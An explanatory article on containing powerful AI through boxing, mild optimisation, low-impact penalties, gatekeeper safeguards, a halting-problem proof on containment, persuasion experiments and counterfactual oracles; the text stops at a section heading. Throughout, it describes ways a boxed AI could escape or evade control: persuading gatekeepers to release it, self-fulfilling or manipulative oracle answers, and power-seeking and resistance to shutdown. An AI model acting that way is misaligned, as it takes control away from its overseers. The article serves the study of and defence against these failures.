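# Boxing and mild optimisation: containing powerful AI by limiting its access to the world or how hard it optimises

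## What boxing and mild optimisation are meant to prevent

AI boxing and mild optimisation are two proposals to limit the harm a powerful AI system could do if its designers gave it a flawed objective. Boxing restricts the system's channels to the outside world, such as its inputs, outputs, network access and any machinery it can move. Mild optimisation restricts how hard the system searches for ways to score higher on its objective. Most of the writing on both concerns future systems more capable than people, up to superintelligences, which would outperform the best human minds in almost every field.

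### Proxy objectives and maximisers

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about in a form that a machine can optimise, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. A maximiser is a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score on its objective. If the proxy omits something people value, a capable maximiser may find actions that score very well but that nobody would have approved.

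The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, since nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

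*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. A person values several attributes, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feasible state therefore sets each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure. If the proxy is the sum of those two, maximising it sets each at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total utility of about 14.

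More generally in the model, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. The main theorem's condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while total utility stays at or above that level. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause this loss.

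The theorem describes a system that pursues its proxy without end. In the recommender example, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, so optimisation helps up to a point. Mild optimisation is an attempt to go no further than that point.

A modest goal does not remove the problem. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. A maximiser still has no natural stopping point, because it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. It can try to raise the probability by applying another coat, checking the colour with more cameras, guarding the car, or painting other cars in case something happens to the first. If converting all reachable matter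 into pink cars raised the probability very slightly, that plan would rank highest.

A target in the middle of the normal range has the same weakness. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI system that makes widgets and whose designers want the output v to be 15. They score it by −(v − 15)². The expected score then splits into two parts:

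E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary competent work satisfies the second part by bringing average output to 15. The first part rewards the system for making output as predictable as it can. Spare capacity would help, as would control over suppliers and anyone who might interfere. Designers could add penalties for using materials and causing disruption, but those penalties would be part of the proxy, and the designers would have to get them right too.

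### Why different objectives favour resources and survival

Extra paint, computing power and security would help the car painter, and they would also help systems with quite different goals. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues summarise an argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that most objectives give a system reason to prevent anyone from changing its objective, avoid destruction, use resources more efficiently, acquire more of them, and improve its own reasoning. The car painter, for example, can't paint if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this overlap in sub-goals instrumental convergence.

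The scale of such a sub-goal depends on the final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system fetching coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas a broad, long-lasting goal supports sub-goals on a much larger scale. Painting one car pink seems as limited a goal as fetching coffee, but it becomes broad and long-lasting once the system also has reason to make sure the car stays pink indefinitely.

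*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this argument. It models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The paper proves that, under certain symmetries in the environment, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. "Most" is counted over the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

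The proof covers less than the informal argument. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which develops the theory further, cautions that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies and that no formal account yet explains when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. Later theorems do extend the result to some suboptimal policies.

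Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it at any cost. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also values other things. He also objects to the argument from counting states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat that network much as it treats shutdown, then counting states is little guide to its attitude to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the inference from instrumental convergence to catastrophic resistance needs strong extra premises.

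The bank example is a weak objection to the pure car painter, which is defined as valuing nothing except a pink car, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that real systems will resemble the painter. Thorstad reports that when he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and suggested infecting everyone with tumours, the model refused on moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act, but it shows that a crudely worded goal need not produce a crude maximiser. Boxing and mild optimisation are best understood as safeguards in case a system turns out closer to the painter than its designers hoped.

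### Controlling capability and selecting motives

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the methods for controlling such a system into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it pursues. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tabulate the division along these lines:

| Class | Method | What the designers do |
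|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Contain the system physically or cut its flow of information, limiting its sensors and actuators |
| | Incentives | Make the system depend on rewards that people control |
| | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware or with inferior data |
| | Tripwires | Set triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical principles into it |
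| | Domesticity | Teach it to behave within certain constraints |
| | Indirect normativity | Give it procedures for selecting better moral rules |
| | Augmentation | Add AI to a benign system, such as a human brain |

In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore list a range of boxing measures: physical isolation, denial of any control over machinery, narrow inputs and outputs, regular resets of the system's memory, and a virtual world in which the system might reveal hostile intentions before it reaches the real one. The two difficulties they name are making the barrier hold and ensuring that the people who talk to the system resist any attempt to persuade them to open it. A boxed car painter might have one spray arm, one tin of paint and no network connection. It could still prefer taking over the paint industry to applying a second coat, but it would have no means of doing so.

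Mild optimisation does not appear in the table and does not fit neatly into either class. Taylor and colleagues describe a mild system as one that reaches its goals pretty well, with fairly high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Some of their examples of similar behaviour are really forms of stunting. Makers of chess programs, for instance, limit how many moves ahead the program looks so that people can enjoy playing against it. Many of the AI systems of 2016 were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimise harder, and Taylor and colleagues expected this mildness to fade as systems improved.

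The more ambitious proposals build mildness into the rule a system uses to choose actions, which brings them closer to motivation selection. Satisficers accept any action whose expected score passes a threshold, and quantilisers choose at random among the better-scoring actions. Even with money, a network connection and a fleet of vans, a painting system built this way would settle for an ordinary paint job. One obstacle for all such designs was the lack of an accepted measure of how hard a system is optimising, which left no obvious quantity to limit.

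### Mild optimisation and low impact

Another proposal is to tell the system to achieve its goal while changing as little else as possible. "Have few side effects" may be easier to define or to learn than a full list of the effects people would regret. Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. A penalty on side effects might deter it from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, even if its instructions didn't mention the neighbours.

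To set such a penalty, designers need a measure of impact. One approach, from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, takes a few key features of the world, predicts how they would turn out if the system acted and if it did nothing, and measures the distance between the two predictions. But in the house example, the family may live there for years, find better work and spend money in the neighbourhood. All of this counts as impact, even though it was the reason for building the house, so the system could lower its impact score by completing the house and keeping the family out.

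The pink car example has a similar flaw. *Low impact*, an Alignment Forum entry, explains that a system might obscure people's vision so that they never notice the new colour. A system that cures cancer might kill enough people to return the death rate to its previous level. A penalty can also fail altogether. If tiny disturbances eventually change the weather everywhere, every available action may carry the maximum penalty, which then gives no reason to prefer a harmless action to a destructive one.

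Low impact changes what the system scores, while mildness limits how hard it works to raise the score. A low-impact maximiser would keep looking for ever smaller reductions in its side effects, and that search is likely to run into any mistake in the measure. A mild system would stop once its impact was reasonably low. But without an impact measure, a mild system could still turn galaxies pink if the plan took very little effort. Arbital therefore treats the two as complements and adds a third ingredient, a small and clearly achievable goal.

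### The case for both, and the common objection

The main argument for boxing and mildness is that they may provide some safety before anyone knows how to specify the right objective. Taylor and colleagues distinguish value specification, which tries to get the objective right, from error tolerance, which tries to keep the consequences small when the objective is wrong. They argue that a superintelligent system that was conservative, low in impact and mild would be much easier to use safely than one that maximised a particular objective. Its failures would be less severe, and its operators could test and correct it while it ran.

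Another argument for boxing is that it gains time. A forum comment titled *Here is my read on the history of the AI boxing debate* proposes keeping a system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where researchers could wipe its memory, limit its speed and study it, and perhaps make faster progress on alignment. The comment also records the reply that this would gain only a little time, because a sufficiently superhuman system would see through the simulation and break out. That reply is weaker for systems of moderate ability, which researchers would study first.

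A common objection is that a system weak or isolated enough to be safe will be too weak or isolated to be useful. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, grants that a computer under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but notes that it would cure no diseases. If the system may instead talk to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes without fully understanding them, then it acts on the world through her and the isolation loses much of its purpose. Arbital's *Boxed AI* looks for a channel too narrow for manipulation and finds a plausible one in a system that reports only whether a given mathematical theorem has a proof, but nobody knows how to use that information to avert a catastrophe.

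Some people think this trade-off is milder. A participant in the online discussion *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that sandboxing would barely reduce the performance of a system that works only on science and engineering, if its training data revealed nothing about people. Another participant answers that a system without access to human knowledge would be far less useful. How much less useful depends on the task, since a system that knows little about people can still do some kinds of mathematics or design, but very little medicine.

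How much is lost by optimising mildly also depends on the task. A car painter loses little by settling for 0.999 instead of 0.9999. But a treatment for Parkinson's disease may lie among plans that no ordinary search would reach, so limiting the search could mean never finding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that if safety techniques do not keep up with a system's intelligence, there will be a wide gap between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. A developer who accepts the limits may then lose ground to a competitor who does not.

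## Two arguments that a box must fail: the AI-box game and the uncomputability proof

Some critics of boxing argue that a sufficiently capable system would persuade whoever reads its output to release it. Others argue that no procedure can reliably tell a harmful program from a harmless one, so nobody could know when it was safe to release the system. The evidence for the first argument comes largely from a role-playing game, and the second depends on a theorem about the limits of computation.

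### The rules and results of the game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, began the AI-box game in 2002 in response to people who thought a sealed computer with one text channel to its programmers would be safe, because the programmers could always refuse to open it. He offered to test this in a private chat, where he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, who reads a boxed system's output and can release it. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper still refused at the end.

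Nathan Russell took up the offer in March 2002, and David McFadzean played in July for $20. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that both let him out. The players had agreed on little except secrecy and the minimum time, so Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards:

- The AI player may not offer anything real, such as money after the game.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
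- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and the authority to do so, and may not consult friends or a committee.
- If the gatekeeper runs a test, such as trying out a cancer cure that the AI has supplied, the AI player decides what the test finds.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

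People then offered much larger stakes, such as $5,000 if he could talk his way out. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. He then stopped, explaining in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The larger stakes may have made the later gatekeepers more stubborn, but five games are too few to tell.

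Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. He set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Bloom and Multicore report that he and Yudkowsky won many of their games but not all. A player called Tuxedage won once as gatekeeper, by persuading the AI player to concede and stay in the box, and once as the AI. To test whether the win as the AI was luck, Tuxedage played the two highest bidders and lost to both. One of those games, priced at $300 to play and $750 for a win, lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Other gatekeepers have also lost, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports one such loss.

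### What a release shows

The game was a reply to people who could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to make them release it. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only with people who held this view and wanted to rely on boxing. If some of them let out a human player within a few hours, their confidence was a poor guide to how they would behave. A real gatekeeper would have to resist for much longer, against a system that might be far more persuasive than any human player.

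The game is much weaker evidence of how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were few games, and the players volunteered or chose one another. Every gatekeeper also knew there was no AI on the other end, so the worst a release could lead to was a lost bet. Someone who freed a fictional AI because its argument was clever might still keep a real one locked up.

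Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private because he thought outsiders who read them would say they would have acted differently, and would learn nothing about their own weaknesses. Something like this happened after *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game in detail. One reader replied that he would never do what that gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI, which may have been true of him. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether a winning argument might work on a careful professional or only worked on that player in that game, and nobody can use the argument to prepare future gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's only hint was that he had used no special trick and had done it "the hard way".

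The rules favour the gatekeeper in one respect, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper agrees to release it. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player designed nanobots that were loose in the atmosphere after the gatekeeper's engineers had checked them. The player conceded that this would amount to escape in real life, but it was not a win under the rules. A reader of the account thought a real AI would be much more likely to use trickery than persuasion.

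### Safeguards that the game leaves out

The rules of the AI-box game give one person sole power over the box, but a developer does not have to. Supporters of boxing suggest that the people who talk to the system should be unable to release it, that they should work in short shifts, and that employers should screen and train them. They also suggest keeping the system's output dry and barring it from certain subjects.

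The AI's task changes most when the gatekeeper has no power to release it. In the discussion of *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a participant suggests that release should not be an official outcome of a given phase of a project. A gatekeeper persuaded by the AI would then have to break the rules or win over colleagues, who would hear the AI's argument from someone less persuasive. Yudkowsky listed similar variants for others to try. In one, a committee must agree to the release. In another, the gatekeeper could physically free the AI but has no right to. In a third, the AI talks secretly to each committee member, who may then report the conversation truthfully or falsely. None of these arrangements would stop a gatekeeper from taking a harmful design out of the room in good faith.

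*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, points out that an AI system can keep a conversation going for as long as its partner chooses, write many possible replies and send the most persuasive, and adjust its approach using what it has learned from everyone else. Replacing the gatekeeper every hour would remove the system's advantage in stamina. But a system that remembered earlier shifts would have had more practice each time, so operators would also need to wipe its memory between shifts.

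Shifts also increase the number of people who might give in. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 gatekeepers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being persuaded. If any one of them can open the box, the chance of release is about 63 per cent. If two people on the same shift must agree, and each has the same independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of release over 100 shifts falls to about 1 per cent. Rotation makes most sense when no gatekeeper can act alone, although two people who hear the same argument may not decide independently.

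The case for training gatekeepers rests mostly on conviction so far. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* calls it absurd that anyone would lose the game, and claims that a gatekeeper could learn to hold out against a much stronger opponent than any human player. Training could cover the more obvious approaches that Bloom and Multicore list, such as offers of wealth and power, or claims that the system needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It would be harder to prepare for another approach on their list, in which the system predicts a disaster and, after it happens, says that it could have prevented it. A gatekeeper who had learned to dismiss unsupported claims would then have some evidence that this one was true.

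### AI against expert persuaders

A person played the AI in every AI-box game. By 2026 researchers could test how well actual AI systems persuade people, although on a different task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically lasting 14 minutes and six exchanges, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They instructed the AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

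The human persuaders ranged from ordinary users of Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In most groups, the best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on agreement, compared with the control conversation, and the additional effect of AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
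|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

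The lead over the coached debaters was measured within one experiment, while the other rows pool several. The coaching tool let 43 returning debaters practise against the AI, see how far they had moved the listener in each earlier conversation, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

Slowing the AI down did remove its lead over the coached debaters. The AI normally answered almost at once with about 294 words. In one group of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' pace, about 55 words after a minute and a half. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims shifted opinion further, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made a larger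 share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

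When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

### From survey participants to gatekeepers

These results weaken the objection that a human player's success is no evidence of what an AI could do. Current systems already persuade people better in short text conversations than the experts in the study did, so an AI may well do better in the game than a human playing its role.

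These results do not show how many gatekeepers would open the box. An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale cannot be converted into the share of people who would break a promise. The closest figure in the study comes from participants who began by opposing the position. After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. But these participants had no duty to keep disagreeing, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a small step, and few people would think the cause dangerous.

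The study also did not test whether people can be trained to resist persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues coached only the persuaders. Knowing that the other party is an AI may offer little protection, since earlier research they cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing the subject might help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

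The experiments are more informative about output formats. Limits on length and speed made the AI only as persuasive as a coached champion debater, who still moved opinion by almost 10 points. A gatekeeper reading short, slow messages would therefore face an AI about as persuasive as a strong human persuader, at least with the systems of 2026. Designs for question-answering systems use much tighter formats, such as a choice from a fixed list of answers, which leave less room for argument.

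Because the effect fades, another possible safeguard is a long delay between the gatekeeper's decision and the release, with a second decision at the end. Yudkowsky's rules don't allow for a real delay. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that the week has passed. A delay would help only if the gatekeeper could do nothing irreversible in the meantime. It would also have to prevent contact between the gatekeeper and the system, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

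### The proof that no perfect checker exists

If people are too easy to persuade, a developer might hand the decision to a program that checks whether the boxed system would do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program could make this check perfectly. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will stop or run forever.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The procedure would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

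Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and can act on the world. A perfect checker, Harm(R, D), would always finish, and would return "true" exactly when running R on D would harm people. A controller would block the program whenever the answer was "true" and let it run otherwise. The proof shows that the checker cannot exist:

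1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I). It runs T on I and, if T ever stops, runs a routine called HarmHumans(), which harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
4. Give HaltHarm to the perfect checker. If the answer is "true", T stops, and if it is "false", T runs forever.
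5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Suppose, for example, that T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so to classify this version of HaltHarm correctly, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. Other choices of T would require it to solve other mathematical problems, with no limit on their difficulty.

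To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program a computer can run, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out general tests for a very wide range of facts about what programs do. They infer from this that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

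### What the proof leaves open

The theorem applies to ordinary software too. An everyday programming language can express any computation, and a program written in one can control equipment that hurts people, so no perfect harm-checker exists for phone apps either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, writing that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine-learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to predict. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how learning systems behave. The theorem applies equally to phones and superintelligence, so it can't show how much more dangerous a superintelligence would be.

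The proof also leaves room for a checker that succeeds on many particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When their paper appeared, there were still about 40 machines with only five internal states that researchers believed never stopped but had not proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be even harder to judge. In 2024, the online collaboration Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case, using proofs tailored to the remaining machines. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a program with a million states that copies its input and stops is much easier to classify than some of those five-state machines.

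The definition of containment is a more important gap. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controller blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A controller that blocked everything would prevent all the harm but fail this definition. So would a checker that let a program run only when it could prove the program safe. That checker could handle HaltHarm by rejecting every program that contains HarmHumans(), without determining whether T stops. It would reject some harmless versions, in which T runs forever and the harmful routine never starts, but losing those would not matter.

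Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept a small but positive error rate. The theorem does not require any of those errors to be approvals of harmful programs, so a cautious checker could err only by rejecting harmless ones. In practice, the checker would also have trouble recognising harm. HarmHumans() is labelled as harmful, but whether a chemical recipe or an email does harm depends on who receives it. The proof assumes, for the sake of argument, that the checker has a precise and reliable account of harm. Developers do not have one, and a checker working from a flawed account could approve something dangerous even if it followed its rules perfectly.

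Physical isolation avoids the theorem in a different way, because it does not require anyone to predict what the program will do. The proof itself relies on such isolation in its third step, where T can carry out any computation without hurting anyone because it has no connection to the world. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Alfonseca and colleagues quote, concluded that an AI should never leave its box, and a developer could follow that advice without solving the halting problem. Whether engineers can build and maintain such complete isolation is a practical question, and several test environments failed to provide it in 2026.

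### The cost of a cautious checker

A cautious checker would have to reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, its designers could list those as exceptions and have the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. But we can infer little from this about how much useful work would be lost, because many different programs can usually do the same job, and some are easier to check than others. For example, a program that searches for a new drug until it finds one may never stop, but a version that gives up after a billion steps certainly will. Developers who know what the checker can handle can write programs that it can verify, though in this case they would lose whatever the longer search would have found.

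This trade-off already arises in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the method works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers have used it in safety-critical systems such as train scheduling. A railway has a known set of tracks, and a collision can be defined exactly. They argue that such restrictions would make the method useless for containing a superintelligence, because people would want the superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and its input would be the state of the world.

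For those problems, a checker that required proof of safety would reject nearly every plan, including the good ones. The effect of a plan to stop an epidemic, for example, depends on how millions of people respond to it, and nobody can describe that precisely enough to prove the plan safe.

Developers lose less if they check the system's products instead of the system. An isolated machine that no one could certify might still write a train timetable, and a simple program could confirm that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time. The same approach would work for a mathematical proof or a circuit design with an exact specification. It would not work for the epidemic plan. Before developers used that plan, people would have to judge it, partly from explanations written by the boxed system.

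## Oracle AI: a system that only answers questions

People who have to judge a plan partly from what a boxed system writes about it need a reason to trust its answers. Most work on this problem concerns oracles, AI systems built only to answer questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford, examined the idea in a report, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed it at greater length.

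The report contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereign" systems, which pursue their own goals. An oracle controls no machinery and communicates with people only through text. It could still persuade a reader to release it, supply a technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared switch it off.

### Why build an oracle at all

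The report argues that imperfect precautions are still worth taking. A sealed computer may be able to persuade people, but it cannot escape by building machines, because it has no factory.

It also argues that a safe oracle would be easier to specify than a safe autonomous system. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values, which someone would have to describe in detail. But they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. The report suggests that this makes specifying a safe oracle many orders of magnitude easier.

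That estimate is probably too generous, because the report later shows how hard it is to define "stays in its box". The definition has to allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser beam aimed at something outside. It also has to treat as "the oracle" any copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and any other program that would behave the same way.

The report recommends simple physical barriers over clever ones. An oracle might hack an advanced lock by blinking a light at it, but without limbs it could not break down a wall. Restricting what the oracle learns is less promising, since a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the questions alone, and people would not know how much they had revealed.

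Another safeguard is to ask only questions that people could answer, given enough time, and to check a random sample of the answers. The checkers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that the oracle cannot treat the test questions differently. Checking 1,000 answers would give a good estimate of how often the oracle is wrong, but could easily miss a rare lie. An oracle that gave one false answer in 100,000 would pass the check about 99 per cent of the time.

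Rewarding the oracle for answers that people like would also give it practice in working out which replies please them, a skill that is useful for manipulating people. The report calls its review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", though it recommends oracles over general-purpose AI as a direction for research.

### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle affects the world whenever someone reads its answer. If its reward depends on whether its predictions come true, it can earn the reward by forecasting events accurately or by giving an answer that causes the events it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may well choose wording that makes its prediction come true.

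*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example of a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts. Investors and customers react to a profit forecast, so a company's profit after publication is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Suppose the company would earn 6 without a forecast. A forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to announce 10.5.

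In other cases, more than one answer may be self-fulfilling. A prediction that a bank will fail may start a run that destroys it, while a prediction that it will survive may keep its customers calm. Either prediction could be accurate once published, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

An oracle that loses points for the square of its error scores better when the outcome is more predictable, which gives it the same incentive as the widget-making system described earlier. A bank's deposits next month are much easier to predict if the bank has collapsed than if it is trading normally. An oracle asked to forecast those deposits could therefore score higher by giving an answer that causes the collapse.

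Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an even worse case. In their model, at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release gives the oracle the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle that maximises reward would give that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs meant to be safe even under this assumption.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

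1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event E, with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, determines whether to hide the answer.
3. If E does not happen, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.

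The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. With a 1 per cent chance of hiding, the expected reward is:

E[R] = 0.01 × E[S(F, o) | E] + 0.99 × 0

Only the hidden case counts, and there nobody has read o, so o cannot influence F. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

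The table applies this to the company that would earn 6 without a forecast. The score here is 100 − (F − o)², which is also a proper scoring rule.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Profit if it is hidden | Score if it is hidden | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 6 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 79.75 | 0.80 |

The self-fulfilling forecast now receives less reward. An answer that persuades the reader to open the box receives no extra reward, because the oracle's reward is fixed at 0 before anyone reads the answer.

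Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast raised the company's profit by 30 per cent.

The chance that an answer is hidden does not change which answer is best, provided the chance is above zero, but it does affect how many questions training requires. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so at 1 per cent it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

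The design also depends on the oracle being unable to influence the random event or the automated scorer. The oracle would gain by making its answer more likely to be hidden under the score in the table, and less likely under a score of −(F − o)², which is never above zero. The scorer also receives the hidden answers, and a malicious one might corrupt it.

### Which questions a counterfactual oracle can answer

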